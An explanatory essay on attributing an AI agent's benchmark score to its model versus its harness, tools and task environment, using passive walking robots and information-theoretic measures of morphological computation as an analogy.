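# How much of an AI agent's competence lies in its environment rather than its model

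## What an AI agent is made of and why its score is hard to credit

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It runs programs, reads and changes files or web pages, and uses each result to choose the next step. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are among the best-known examples. A user describes a fault in a program, and the agent looks for the faulty file, edits it and tests the repair. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents by giving them a set of tasks and counting the successes. The score depends on the language model, but also on the software around it, the computer the agent works on and how long the evaluator lets it run, though readers often attribute the score to the model alone.

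The model is the trained neural network, which can only take in text or images and produce output. The harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software around the model that presents tools, manages what text reaches the model, returns errors and determines when to retry or stop. Anthropic's glossary for its coding product states that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats an ordinary question and answer as the limiting case of an agent, with one call to the model and no action in the outside world.

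Tools are programs that the model can call through the harness, such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. The task environment is everything the agent acts on: files, websites, network access, feedback from running code, and other agents or people. Writers divide these parts differently. Anthropic's glossary counts the tools and the execution environment as part of the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It gives the harness six jobs: turning raw signals into observations, choosing what enters the model's input, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing the state of the work, and checking or restraining what happens. A finer division is useful for testing, because an evaluator can remove a tool or change a file without changing the rest of the harness.

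### One coding task, step by step

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) sketches a small coding task in which an agent must fix a program that lets people log in with the password field empty. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the stages of such a run in OpenAI's Codex.

Before the model produces any output, the harness assembles a prompt, the text from which the model will work. The user's request comes last in the prompt, after general instructions that can be specific to the model in use, a description of each available tool, rules about which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The harness's developers wrote much of this text.

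The harness then sends the prompt to the model. Software splits the text into tokens, which are numbered word fragments, and the model produces new tokens one at a time. The output is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that searches the project for the word "password". The model chooses that command, but at this point the command is only text. Guo and colleagues emphasize the difference between a proposed action and an executed one, because the harness has to validate the proposal and then pass it on or sometimes reject it.

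Next the harness runs the command in the task environment, which determines the output. A project may or may not have tests, and an error message may identify the faulty line or give no useful detail. Neither the model nor the harness contains this information, but it can determine whether a run succeeds. The harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model, which produces another request.

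The loop then repeats, with the model choosing each step based on the result of the last. For the instruction "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists a plausible sequence: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In a long run, the harness also has to limit the text it sends, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls and exhaust the window, so Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter version once the history passes a set length. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost from the summary. If an agent ignores such an instruction two hours into a job, the model may have disregarded it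 or the harness may have deleted it.

The run ends when the model produces a closing message instead of a tool call. The harness or the evaluator can also stop it when the agent has used up its time or its token budget, which is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that the agent may process on a task.

The grader then judges a task like this mainly by its outcome, meaning the final state of the task environment, rather than by any closing message from the agent saying that the login page is now secure. In Anthropic's example, the tests check that the program rejects an empty password and a missing one. The score also depends on how the tests are written. If the instruction asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, a competent agent can fail.

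Two runs in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrate how hard it is to tell from a grade which part of an agent was responsible for the result. The model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in a picture using the image editor GIMP, once in a harness called openJiuwen and once in another called PI. In both runs it wrote a command that left GIMP waiting for input indefinitely. openJiuwen's command line stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout notice. From this the model worked out that its script lacked an instruction to quit GIMP. It then found the finished picture already on the disk, checked it and passed. PI sets no default time limit on commands, and the model had not set one either, so the command returned nothing and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no picture.

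Li and colleagues conclude that "the harness supplied the signal and the model supplied the recovery". That is a fair account of the successful run, but it is harder to say whether the harness or the model was responsible for the failed one. A time limit in the harness would probably have prevented the failure, but a more cautious model might have too. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set explicit time limits on more than half of its commands when working in PI.

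### From single runs to a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of grading them. Each task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, consists of an instruction, a packaged computer environment with software and files, a known-correct solution, tests, and limits on processors, memory and time (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks as Software*). A trial is one attempt at one task. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run several trials of each task. The pass rate is the share of trials that succeed.

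A percentage point is the unit for the difference between two percentages. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the model GPT-5.5 has a pass rate of 83.4% in the Codex CLI harness and 78.2% in the Terminus 2 harness. The gap is 5.2 percentage points, although the higher figure is nearly 7% larger than the lower one. The leaderboard lists a margin of 2.2 points for the Codex CLI score.

Margins like this often express a confidence interval, which is a range calculated from the results. If the test were repeated many times, ranges calculated this way would contain the true pass rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The interval is wide when there are few tasks. With one trial on each of 63 tasks and about half of them solved, it extends roughly 12 percentage points to either side.

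A pass rate is also a poor measure of consistency. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Each row of the leaderboard names a harness and a model, which is more detail than many published scores include but is still incomplete. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it acts. The tools, task environment and budget also vary. A configuration is a particular combination of model, effort setting, harness, tools, task environment and budget, and a score always belongs to one configuration.

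Time limits can make a slower harness look less capable. When Buchanan and colleagues gave agents more time on Terminal-Bench tasks, a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT 5.4 closed, and a 30-point gap on the smaller GPT 5.4 mini shrank to 5 points, so much of the apparent difference in ability was a difference in speed. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

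### The question

Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of 63 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks in the OpenHands harness and 30% of the same tasks in the PI harness. It is unclear which figure reflects the model's competence.

Each figure is the pass rate of a particular configuration, so neither is more correct than the other. *S*(*m*, *h*) denotes the score of model *m* in harness *h*, with the tools counted as part of the harness for now. The two scores differ by 27 points, which is the effect of moving this model from PI to OpenHands on these tasks, not the harness's share of the 57. Removing the harness wouldn't reveal that share, because a model without a harness can't edit a file and would score zero. A harness without a model also scores zero. If each part were credited with the points lost when it is removed, both would get all 57, for a total of 114.

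Nor is OpenHands worth 27 points to whatever model someone puts in it. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI than in OpenHands.

One could settle the matter by defining a model's competence as its best score in any harness. Claude Opus 5's competence would then be 57% or above, since a better harness may exist. If competence is instead the average over the harnesses tried, these two give 44%. If it is the score in some plain standard harness, it depends on who picks the standard. All three definitions are defensible, and they can rank the same two models differently.

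Guo and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck in agent performance lies in the model, the harness or the coupling between them. An evaluator can measure by experiment how far a score moves when one part of the configuration changes and the others stay fixed. But experiments may not be able to show whether these movements add up to a share of the score that belongs to the model and would carry over to an untested configuration.

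### Who needs an answer

A company buying an agent can partly evaluate it without separating the model's contribution from its environment's, using the score and price of the whole configuration on work like its own. But it rarely finds that exact combination on a leaderboard, and it will want to replace the model when a better one comes out, so it has to guess how much of a published result will carry over. Cost also depends on the harness. In *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on everyday tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost about three times as much to run in the OpenClaw harness as in PI.

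Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, need to know the most that any user could get from the model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that carefully written prompts and access to tools can raise a model's performance after training. An evaluator who tests Claude Opus 5 only in PI and reports 30% has underestimated what a user with OpenHands can get from it. This error does little harm for coding tasks, but if the tasks were cyberattacks, it could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

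Developers have a further problem when the product they ship differs from the one they tested, and the difference can be too small to notice. After users complained for weeks that Claude's responses had become worse, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its products, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). On March 4 it lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. On April 16 it added a line to the prompt asking for shorter messages. None of these changes altered the trained network, and customers who reached the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

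The cause of the complaints was in the configuration around the model, though they had looked like complaints about the model itself. Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problem. Its staff tested the new prompt line for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations they ran, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Among its remedies, Anthropic said that more of its employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code rather than the version it uses to test new features.

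### The same problem in robots

Roboticists met this difficulty before language-model agents existed. A robot's controller computes the commands for its motors, but how well the robot walks or grips also depends on the spring in its legs, the softness of its fingers, and the ground or object they touch. The controller corresponds to the model. The body and the ground correspond to the harness, tools and task environment, because they turn commands into movement and shape the signals that return to the controller. The comparison is inexact in one respect, because a harness is itself a program and contains rules for retrying and stopping that a roboticist would normally put in the controller. The problem of dividing the credit is still much the same, since walking requires a body and usually a controller too, although some bodies can walk without one.

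## What robots show about work done by bodies and surroundings

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used an ant to explain how surroundings influence behavior. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he follows the ant across a beach on its way home. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Drawn on paper, its path looks irregular and could be mistaken for the track of a skier or of a boat sailing upwind. Simon attributes the path's complexity to the surface of the beach. The ant may need only a rough sense of where home is and a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything it can't cross.

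Simon called this an empirical hypothesis. One could test it by giving a machine of the ant's size a few such rules and checking whether it behaves like the ant on similar ground. Simon then extended the hypothesis to human thinking, but he counted a person's memory as part of the environment. This places most of what a person knows outside the thinker and leaves only a few fixed properties of the mind inside. How simple an agent looks therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

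The ant example shows that surroundings can explain the form of behavior, but not that they help it succeed. The pebbles make the path crooked, and the ant would get home sooner without them. Walking machines are a stronger case because the body and the ground help produce the walking.

### Walking without a controller

The engineer Tad McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, described a class of two-legged machines that walk down a shallow slope with no active control and no energy source except gravity. His inspiration came partly from a toy that waddles down ramps.

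McGeer's explanation starts with a wagon wheel that has lost its rim, so that it rolls from spoke to spoke. Each time a spoke hits the ground, the collision takes away some of the wheel's speed, and on a level floor the wheel soon stops. On a slope, gravity replaces the loss. Let *v* be the speed just after one collision, *η* the fraction of speed that survives a collision, and *G* the amount that gravity adds to the square of the speed during a step. The speed after the next collision, *v*′, is then given by

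*v*′² = *η*²(*v*² + *G*).

The speed repeats from step to step when *v*² = *η*²*G*/(1 − *η*²). A faster wheel loses more energy in each collision than it gains from the slope, and a slower wheel loses less. Any error in *v*² shrinks to *η*² times its size at each step, although no part of the wheel measures or corrects its speed.

The two-legged machine keeps two of the spokes as stiff legs with curved feet and a hinge at the hip. One leg carries the weight and tips forward over its foot like an upside-down pendulum. The other swings forward like an ordinary pendulum and lands when the two legs make equal and opposite angles. The legs then exchange roles. Their shape and weight set the timing. In an idealized version, a step takes about two-thirds as long as a full free swing of the leg, whatever the length of the step.

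McGeer's test machine walked at 0.46 meters per second on a slope of 2.5%. McGeer calculated that an error in its walking speed shrinks to 70% of its size with each step, so about a sixth remains after five steps. A mismatch between speed and step length shrinks more slowly, to 83% of its size with each step, and reverses direction each time.

The test machine had tiny motors that lifted its feet so they wouldn't scrape the ground, but gravity alone drove it forward. Later walkers have knees that bend passively, so their feet clear the ground without a motor. One built at Cornell University, 85 centimeters tall and with swinging arms, walks down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a meter per second with no motor, sensor or computer.

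### What the walker gives up

Such a machine works only on suitable ground. McGeer calculated that the test machine's gait would become unstable on slopes below 0.8%. For the rimless wheel, *Stability Principle Underlying Passive Dynamic Walking of Rimless Wheel* (2026) derives the minimum slope from the condition that the wheel must have enough energy to get over its supporting spoke mid-step. The paper leaves the maximum slope to future work.

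Steep slopes cause a different failure. In the simplest mathematical model of a two-legged walker, every step is the same on a gentle slope. As the slope increases, the time per step starts to alternate between two values, then cycles through four, and then becomes irregular. Above about 0.019 radians, or 1.1 degrees, the model has no stable gait. Real machines can walk on steeper slopes, and *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004) gives a practical range of about 2 to 10 degrees.

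The gait also depends on the legs, and the position of the weight matters more than its amount. If the legs' weight sits too close to the hip, the swinging leg comes forward too late to catch the fall of the other one. Moving the legs' weight forward or backward by a few millimeters noticeably changed how McGeer's machine felt when started by hand. A little friction in the hip joint can also stop the machine from walking, so McGeer used ball bearings. Other changes do little harm. In McGeer's calculations, a walker whose legs differ in mass by 10% keeps going, in a pattern that repeats every four steps, and extra weight at the hip makes walking more efficient.

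The walker must also be started correctly. Many passive walkers tolerate only a few percent of error in starting speed, although McGeer found that a person can learn to launch one with little or no practice. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (2014) cites Schwab and Wisse's earlier finding that, in the simplest model, the set of starting states that lead to stable walking is very small and thin. In *Extracting the Full Power of Morphological Computation* (2014), the roboticist Akio Ishiguro praises these machines for their energy efficiency but describes the environments they can adapt to as "greatly limited".

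### Adding a small controller

A passive walker runs out of energy on level ground. Collins and colleagues built three robots that keep most of the passive motion but replace gravity as the power source with small motors or air-powered muscles.

The Cornell robot pushes off with one ankle when the other foot reaches the ground. Switches under the feet trigger the push, a latch locks each knee as the leg straightens, and the hip swings freely. The control program has 68 lines of code. A second robot, built at Delft, has a program of about 30 lines, and the only thing it senses is when a foot touches the ground. Collins and colleagues estimate that the sensors in each robot send the controller about 10 bits of information per step.

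To compare energy use across machines, researchers divide the energy spent by weight and distance. The Cornell robot scores about 0.2, the same as a walking person, while Collins and colleagues estimate 3.2 for Honda's Asimo, a humanoid robot whose computer controls every joint angle at all times. The Delft robot scores 1.3, so a passive design doesn't guarantee human efficiency. Asimo can also turn, climb stairs, step sideways and avoid obstacles. The Cornell robot can't do any of these, which is part of why a short program is enough for it.

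The third robot, from MIT, learned its controller. Before training, it could already walk down a ramp with its motors holding still. It then learned to walk on flat ground in 10 to 20 minutes, without a computer simulation, and the learned controller was more stable than any the team had designed by hand. The learning algorithm contributed to this result, but so did the body, which already had a stable gait before training.

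A controller that suits one body may be useless in another. In *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (2017), Buckingham and Bongard give the example of a walking controller developed for a simulated robot in which each leg's mass sits at a single point, which may fail in a more realistic robot with mass spread unevenly along the legs. They also describe an experiment by Izquierdo and Bührmann in which the same controller made a one-legged body walk and a wheeled body steer by a chemical signal, so it would be hard to say what that controller can do without naming the body.

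### Feet, grippers, eyes and springs

Many animals and robots combine an active controller with a body that makes control easier. The philosopher Vincent Müller and the roboticist Matej Hoffmann collect several examples in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017).

A gecko can climb smooth walls because of van der Waals forces, weak attractions between molecules that act only at very short range. Its feet therefore need extremely close contact with the wall, which the gecko achieves by yielding to the surface at several scales. Its limbs and body bend over centimeters, the toes and the ridges under them over millimeters, and the hairs on the ridges over thousandths of a millimeter. Each hair ends in hundreds of tips that adapt to features smaller than 500 nanometers. Stickybot, a climbing robot that also yields at several scales, can climb glass, tile and plastic.

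The coffee gripper replaces a robot's fingers with a bag of ground coffee. The robot presses the loose bag onto an object, and the grounds flow around it. A pump then sucks out the air, jamming the grounds together and hardening the bag in its new shape. The bag holds the object by friction, by interlocking with it and, where it forms a seal, by suction. The gripper can hold steel springs and raw eggs without any sensor to detect their shape. The robot still has to bring the bag to the right place and run the pump.

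Bodies can also help with perception. When a fly travels in a straight line, it can judge an object's distance from how fast the object moves across its view. If the fly's speed is *v*, an object at distance *D* and angle *θ* from the direction of flight crosses the eye at an angular speed of *v* sin *θ* / *D*. A near object almost straight ahead can therefore have the same angular speed as a far one to the side. If the eye's light-sensitive cells were evenly spaced, the fly's brain would have to correct for sin *θ*. But in the housefly, the angle between neighboring cells grows in proportion to sin *θ*, so the cells are closer together toward the front. The time an image takes to pass from one cell to the next then depends only on *D*/*v*, and identical motion-detecting circuits can serve the whole eye. Franceschini and colleagues analyzed this arrangement and used it in a robot that avoids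 obstacles.

*Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) measured how much sensor placement can change the number of controllers that succeed at a task. In a simplified mathematical model, a wheeled robot with two light sensors had to reach a lamp from four starting positions. Its controller consisted of two adjustable numbers. Powers tried the same 14,641 controllers with each of 6,561 sensor placements. With the sensors in the usual symmetrical position at the front, 57 controllers (0.4%) succeeded from all four starting positions. With the best placement, which was asymmetrical, 2,255 (15.4%) did. Good placements were rare, so the typical effect of moving a sensor is much smaller.

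In a few experiments the body works as a computer in the ordinary sense. Hauser and colleagues simulated networks of dozens of masses joined by springs. An input signal pushes on the network, which wobbles in a complicated way that depends on the current input and the recent past. A simple program computes a weighted sum of the network's movements, and training changes only the weights. When the output was fed back into the springs, the networks reproduced the behavior of several mathematical oscillators and generated motor patterns for four gaits of a four-legged robot. Other researchers obtained similar results with a silicone arm modeled on an octopus's. Müller and Hoffmann think these results demonstrate a principle but that its practical use remains unproven.

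### The dispute over offloading

Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" for the contribution to a robot's behavior that comes from its body and surroundings rather than its controller. In a classic book, Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard define it as processes performed by the body that "otherwise would have to be performed by the brain". Their example is a robot with springy legs crossing uneven ground. The springs absorb each bump, while a stiff robot would have to compute an adjustment for it. Many writers describe this as offloading computation from the brain to the body.

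Müller and Hoffmann point out that the claim has two readings. Springy legs might reduce the total computation that walking requires, without taking over any of it. Or the total might stay the same, with some of the computation moved to the legs.

To decide whether a body computes, Müller and Hoffmann adopt a strict test from Horsman and colleagues. Someone must encode a question in the state of a physical system, let the system run, and decode its final state as the answer. The mass-spring networks pass this test, but the passive walker fails because its builders want the walking itself and no one reads an answer from it. Müller and Hoffmann call it a "physical system going about its business". The walker also has no brain from which computation could have been offloaded. The gecko is even harder to describe as a case of offloading, because without its special feet it would fall off the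 wall however large its brain was.

They therefore sort the cases into three groups. The bodies of the walker, the gecko's foot and the coffee gripper make control easier, the fly's eye makes perception easier, and the mass-spring networks compute. The walker fits a little awkwardly because it has no controller, but the description suits the Cornell robot, with its 68 lines of code, very well.

The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski agrees in *Morphological Computation* (2018) that the walker doesn't compute, but he rejects the test. He objects that a sufficiently inventive encoding can make any physical system appear to compute anything, which Horsman and colleagues had tried to prevent by ruling out descriptions that someone can apply only after the fact. He also objects that the definition requires a user. Under it, a homing missile that killed every observer would stop computing on impact,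 which Miłkowski considers absurd.

Miłkowski's criterion is whether the same process could run on different materials. A thermostat's threshold can be a voltage or a pulse of light, as long as the next part responds to it correctly. The walker depends on gravity and the actual weight of its legs, which no signal could replace.

Miłkowski also argues that bodies often remove the need for a computation without performing it. A female cricket finds a male by following his song. A robot that imitates this with an ordinary microphone picks up sound from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz and has to filter out the noise in software. The cricket's ears respond mainly to sound between 4 and 5 kilohertz and are highly directional. With copies of those ears, the robot doesn't need the filtering program, so Miłkowski concludes that the computation was avoided rather than offloaded. The ears do filter sound physically,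 but calling that computation would extend the term to any physical process with a useful result, including sieving, and it would no longer distinguish computers from other objects.

The passive walker is also best described as avoiding calculations. Asimo's computer has to control each joint angle throughout a step. The passive walker has no controller calculating those angles, and its legs don't calculate them either. Pfeifer and Bongard are right that a suitable body can greatly reduce the control a robot needs, but this doesn't imply that the body took over the calculations.

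It is also unclear how much computation the passive walker avoids, since this depends on the robot used for comparison. It avoids a lot compared with Asimo, but only 68 lines of code and some switches compared with the Cornell robot, and doing without these confines it to slopes. Miłkowski also mentions this drawback, noting that a solution built into a body is hard to adapt to a new environment.

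The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Pfeifer and Bongard asked "how much computation is really done by a spring in the joint" and wondered whether that was the right question. Miłkowski thinks it is more important to measure how much a good body helps, and roboticists have proposed formulas for this.

An experiment by Rückert and Neumann, which Müller and Hoffmann describe, shows one reason this is difficult. They simulated a four-link pendulum that had to keep its balance when disturbed. They varied the lengths of the links and the friction and stiffness of the joints, and trained a new controller for each body. Some bodies needed only simple controllers, as the idea of offloading would suggest. But the best body depended on the type of controller. The body and controller interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other, so the two effects can't simply be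 added. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern when they did better in different harnesses.

### The same distinctions in an agent

All three kinds of help have counterparts in an AI agent. Suppose a model has to add up 40,000 sales figures. It writes a short command, a program computes the sum, and the model reads the answer. This meets Müller and Hoffmann's strict test, with the model as the user that encodes the question and decodes the result. The model is literally offloading work, because it could have attempted the sum in its own output, probably with mistakes.

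A file viewer that numbers every line makes perception easier, because the model can identify a line to change by copying its number instead of counting. The timeout notice that helped Kimi K3 finish its picture in openJiuwen also made perception easier, by turning a silent failure into text the model could use.

Arranging a task so that a hard step never arises helps an agent much as the slope helped the walker. For example, an evaluator may supply a computer with compatible versions of all the necessary software already installed. An agent on a bare machine might spend an hour resolving version conflicts, but here someone did that work before the run, so neither the model nor the harness has to. McGeer likewise adjusted the walker's legs before letting it go. A high score in this setting is no evidence that the agent could have installed the software, and the score may drop on a machine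 where it has to.

Some contributions of the environment resemble the gecko's foot, because no amount of ability in the model could replace them. For example, a model without network access can't read a web page published this morning.

The comparison with robots is limited because everything in an agent's harness computes. Müller and Hoffmann could conclude that bodies rarely compute, because legs and feet are ordinary physical objects, but even a harness's line-number display has to count the lines. For agents, the three groups can therefore only describe what a part does for the model on a given task, and even then they can overlap. A file viewer that also highlights the line that probably contains the fault does part of the diagnosis.

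Developers can also easily move work between the parts of a software agent. They can put the rule "run the tests before finishing" in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or write it into the harness so that the tests always run. The agent may behave the same either way, but the model contributes less in the second case. In a robot, moving work from the controller to the legs usually means building new legs. The flexibility of software also helps evaluators, who can easily make an exact copy of a harness and try it with a different model.

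A more serious difference is that the model can change its own tools. The passive walker can't move the weight in its legs. The closest example is a soft robot that Powers helped develop, which inflates to roll across flat ground and flattens to crawl up slopes of about 14 degrees. But it can only switch between shapes its designers made possible. A coding agent that can edit files and run commands can write a program for a step it keeps repeating, then use it as a tool. If its permissions allow, it can even edit the harness.

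An agent may save such a program and reuse it on the next task. Under Simon's boundary, the program is part of the environment, along with the rest of the agent's memory, even though the model wrote it. If the evaluator wipes the disk between tasks, the model has to write the program again each time. Otherwise, later scores depend partly on the agent's earlier work, and the order of the tasks can affect the result.

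## How roboticists measure the body's share

Müller and Hoffmann's three groups describe the kind of help a body gives, but not how much. Pfeifer and Scheier had complained that morphological computation was intuitively plausible but that attempts to quantify it had failed. In *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013), Zahedi and Ay proposed two formulas, which roboticists have since mostly built on or disputed.

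They first considered measuring how simple the controller is, but rejected the idea because the passive walker has no controller and they didn't know how BigDog's worked. BigDog is a four-legged robot that can keep its balance on very slippery ground. In both cases, however, an observer can record the movement and ask how much of it the controller's commands account for.

### The loop and the two measures

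Zahedi and Ay divide behavior into short time steps. *W* is the state of the world at one step, *A* is the command the controller sends to the motors, and *W*′ is the state of the world one step later. The "world" includes everything physical, including the robot's own body, the ground and any nearby objects. For a robot's leg, *W* might be the leg's angle and speed, *A* a motor voltage, and *W*′ the angle and speed a hundredth of a second later.

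The current state affects the next one both directly and through the controller. A leg that is already swinging tends to keep swinging, but sensors also send the leg's state to the controller, which responds with a command that moves the leg. Morphological computation should include only the direct effect, so the formulas have to separate the effect of *W* from the effect of *A*.

They do this with information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, a choice among eight equally likely states has 3 bits, and a certain event has none. The general formula for this uncertainty, called entropy, is *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X* for someone who already knows *Z*:

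*I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = *H*(*X* | *Z*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*, *Z*).

Suppose an observer knows the leg's current angle and speed and wants to predict the next ones. If the motor is too weak to affect the swing, learning the voltage won't improve the prediction, and *I*(*W*′; *A* | *W*) is zero. If the motor can throw the leg in either direction, learning the voltage helps a lot.

The two measures are

MC_A = 1 − *I*(*W*′; *A* | *W*) / ln |*W*|

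MC_W = *I*(*W*′; *W* | *A*) / ln |*W*|

where |*W*| is the number of states the world can be in. The logarithm of that number is the most information there could be about the next state, in the units that natural logarithms give, so dividing by it puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. MC_A starts at 1 and falls by whatever the action adds to the prediction. MC_W starts at 0 and rises by whatever the current state of the world adds. On both scales, 1 should mean that the body and its surroundings determine what happens next, and 0 that the controller does.

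### Four lamps

The measures are easiest to compare when each variable has only two values. Let *W* be whether a lamp is on or off, *A* one of two commands, and *W*′ the lamp's state a moment later. The maximum information is then 1 bit. In the first three examples, the lamp is on half the time, and someone chooses the command by tossing a coin.

If the switch is jammed, the lamp stays as it was, whatever the command. Someone who knows the lamp's current state can already predict its next one, so the command adds nothing and MC_A is 1. MC_W is also 1, because learning the current state removes a full bit of uncertainty for someone who knows only the command.

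A lamp with a two-position switch always obeys the command "on" or "off". The command removes one bit of uncertainty about the lamp's next state for someone who knows its current state, so MC_A is 0. The current state adds nothing for someone who knows the command, so MC_W is also 0.

Pressing a push button reverses the lamp, and leaving it alone changes nothing, a relation logicians call exclusive-or. Neither the lamp's current state nor the command alone helps predict the next state, but together they determine it. If the lamp's current state is already known, the command adds a full bit of information about the next state, so MC_A is 0. MC_W is 1 because the current state adds just as much when the command is already known.

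A **matching operator** gives the command "on" whenever the lamp is already on and "off" whenever it is already off, and the lamp never changes. The command and the lamp's state can each be worked out from the other, so knowing both gives no more information than knowing one. MC_A is therefore 1 and MC_W is 0.

The measures agree about the jammed switch and the two-position switch, where one influence alone determines what happens. They give opposite results for the push button and the matching operator, although both formulas are reasonable interpretations of the same idea.

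In the push button example, the lamp and the command interact. Only 1 bit is available, but each adds a full bit once the other is known. The same double counting arose when the model and the harness could each be credited with all 57 points of a score. With the matching operator, the two influences are correlated, and neither adds anything once the other is known, even though the next state is perfectly predictable.

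An experiment can resolve the second difficulty. Someone could give the command "off" while the lamp is on and see whether it turns off. This would distinguish a working switch from a jammed one, which the operator's records can't do. A similar experiment would reveal nothing new about the push button, because the commands were already random and the result still depends on both influences together.

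### A pendulum and a simple vehicle

Zahedi and Ay tested the measures on a model with two-valued variables, in which they could adjust how strongly the world and the action affected the next state. When the two were equally strong, the next state followed them if they agreed and was random if they didn't. If the world and the action are also independent and each value is equally likely, the formulas give the body a share of about 0.69 under MC_A but about 0.31 under MC_W, even though the two influences are equal.

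Zahedi and Ay's second experiment used a simulated pendulum that could swing all the way around. A controller tried to keep it turning at one revolution per second and could change the force it applied 100 times a second. They varied how large an error the controller would tolerate before acting and how noisy its speed sensor was. A robot rarely has access to the full state of the world, so they calculated versions of the measures that use sensor readings instead.

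With a tolerant controller and no noise, the pendulum needed no force after about two seconds. The versions of MC_A were close to 1, as expected. The versions of MC_W reached only about 0.54, their highest value in the experiment. MC_W can reach 1 only if the system uses all its possible states equally often, and a steadily turning pendulum doesn't.

With zero tolerance and no noise, the controller acted at every step. Zahedi and Ay designed this setting to resemble Asimo's constant control of its joints, so they expected no morphological computation. The versions of MC_W were near 0, but those of MC_A were again near 1. As with the matching operator, the sensor reading completely determined the command, so the command could add no information to it.

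Such a disagreement is not a reliable sign that a noise-free controller is reacting directly to its sensors, although Zahedi and Ay suggest treating it as one. In their two-valued model, a completely random next state also gives an MC_A of 1 and an MC_W of 0.

Zahedi and Ay also discuss a vehicle imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, which has two light sensors wired directly to two motors. Depending on the wiring, it drives toward a light or away from it. Its MC_W is 0 and its MC_A is 1. The first is right if the wires count as a controller, because the controller then determines most of the behavior, and the second is right if they count as part of the body. Nobody can tell from recordings of the vehicle's movements where the controller ends. Zahedi and Ay concluded that their measures were "not the final answer" and that a better one would have to combine them.

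### Dividing the information into four parts

Two years later, in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015) tried to explain the disagreement. They divided the information that *W* and *A* together give about *W*′ into four parts. The first is available only from the world, and the second only from the action. The third, shared information, is available from either one. The fourth, joint information, which many papers call synergy, is available only from both together.

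MC_W, before the division by ln |*W*|, is the world's unique information plus the joint information. MC_A subtracts the action's unique information plus the same joint information. Shared information appears in neither. Each of the four lamps consists entirely of one part:

| Lamp | MC_A | MC_W | World only | Action only | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed switch | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
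| Two-position switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Push button | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Matching operator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Calculating the parts in more complicated cases requires an extra assumption. The four parts must add up to the total. The shared part plus the world's unique part must equal what *W* alone gives, and the shared part plus the action's unique part must equal what *A* alone gives. That makes three equations for four unknowns, and researchers have proposed several ways to supply a fourth equation.

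Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh use a rule from Bertschinger and colleagues, under which the unique and shared parts may depend only on how *W*′ varies with *W* and how it varies with *A*, taken separately. The procedure considers every possible system with those same two relationships. For each system, it calculates how much *W* helps predict *W*′ once *A* is known, and it takes the smallest result as the world's unique information. For the push button, *W*′ is unrelated to *W* and to *A* when each is taken separately. The same is true of a lamp that turns on and off at random. Knowing *W* doesn't help predict that lamp's state, so the world's unique information is zero.

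They propose this unique part as the measure of morphological computation. In a two-valued model with a strong interaction, MC_W stayed positive even when the action had more separate influence than the world, and it grew as both separate influences disappeared, whereas the unique part did neither. The unique part fits the usual definition of morphological computation but leaves out everything that body and controller achieve together. For a robot whose springy legs work well only with a suitable controller, that joint contribution could be most of what a designer cares about.

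The decomposition also doesn't divide the credit for the matching operator. It accurately labels the whole bit "shared", but that label doesn't show whether the lamp's switch works.

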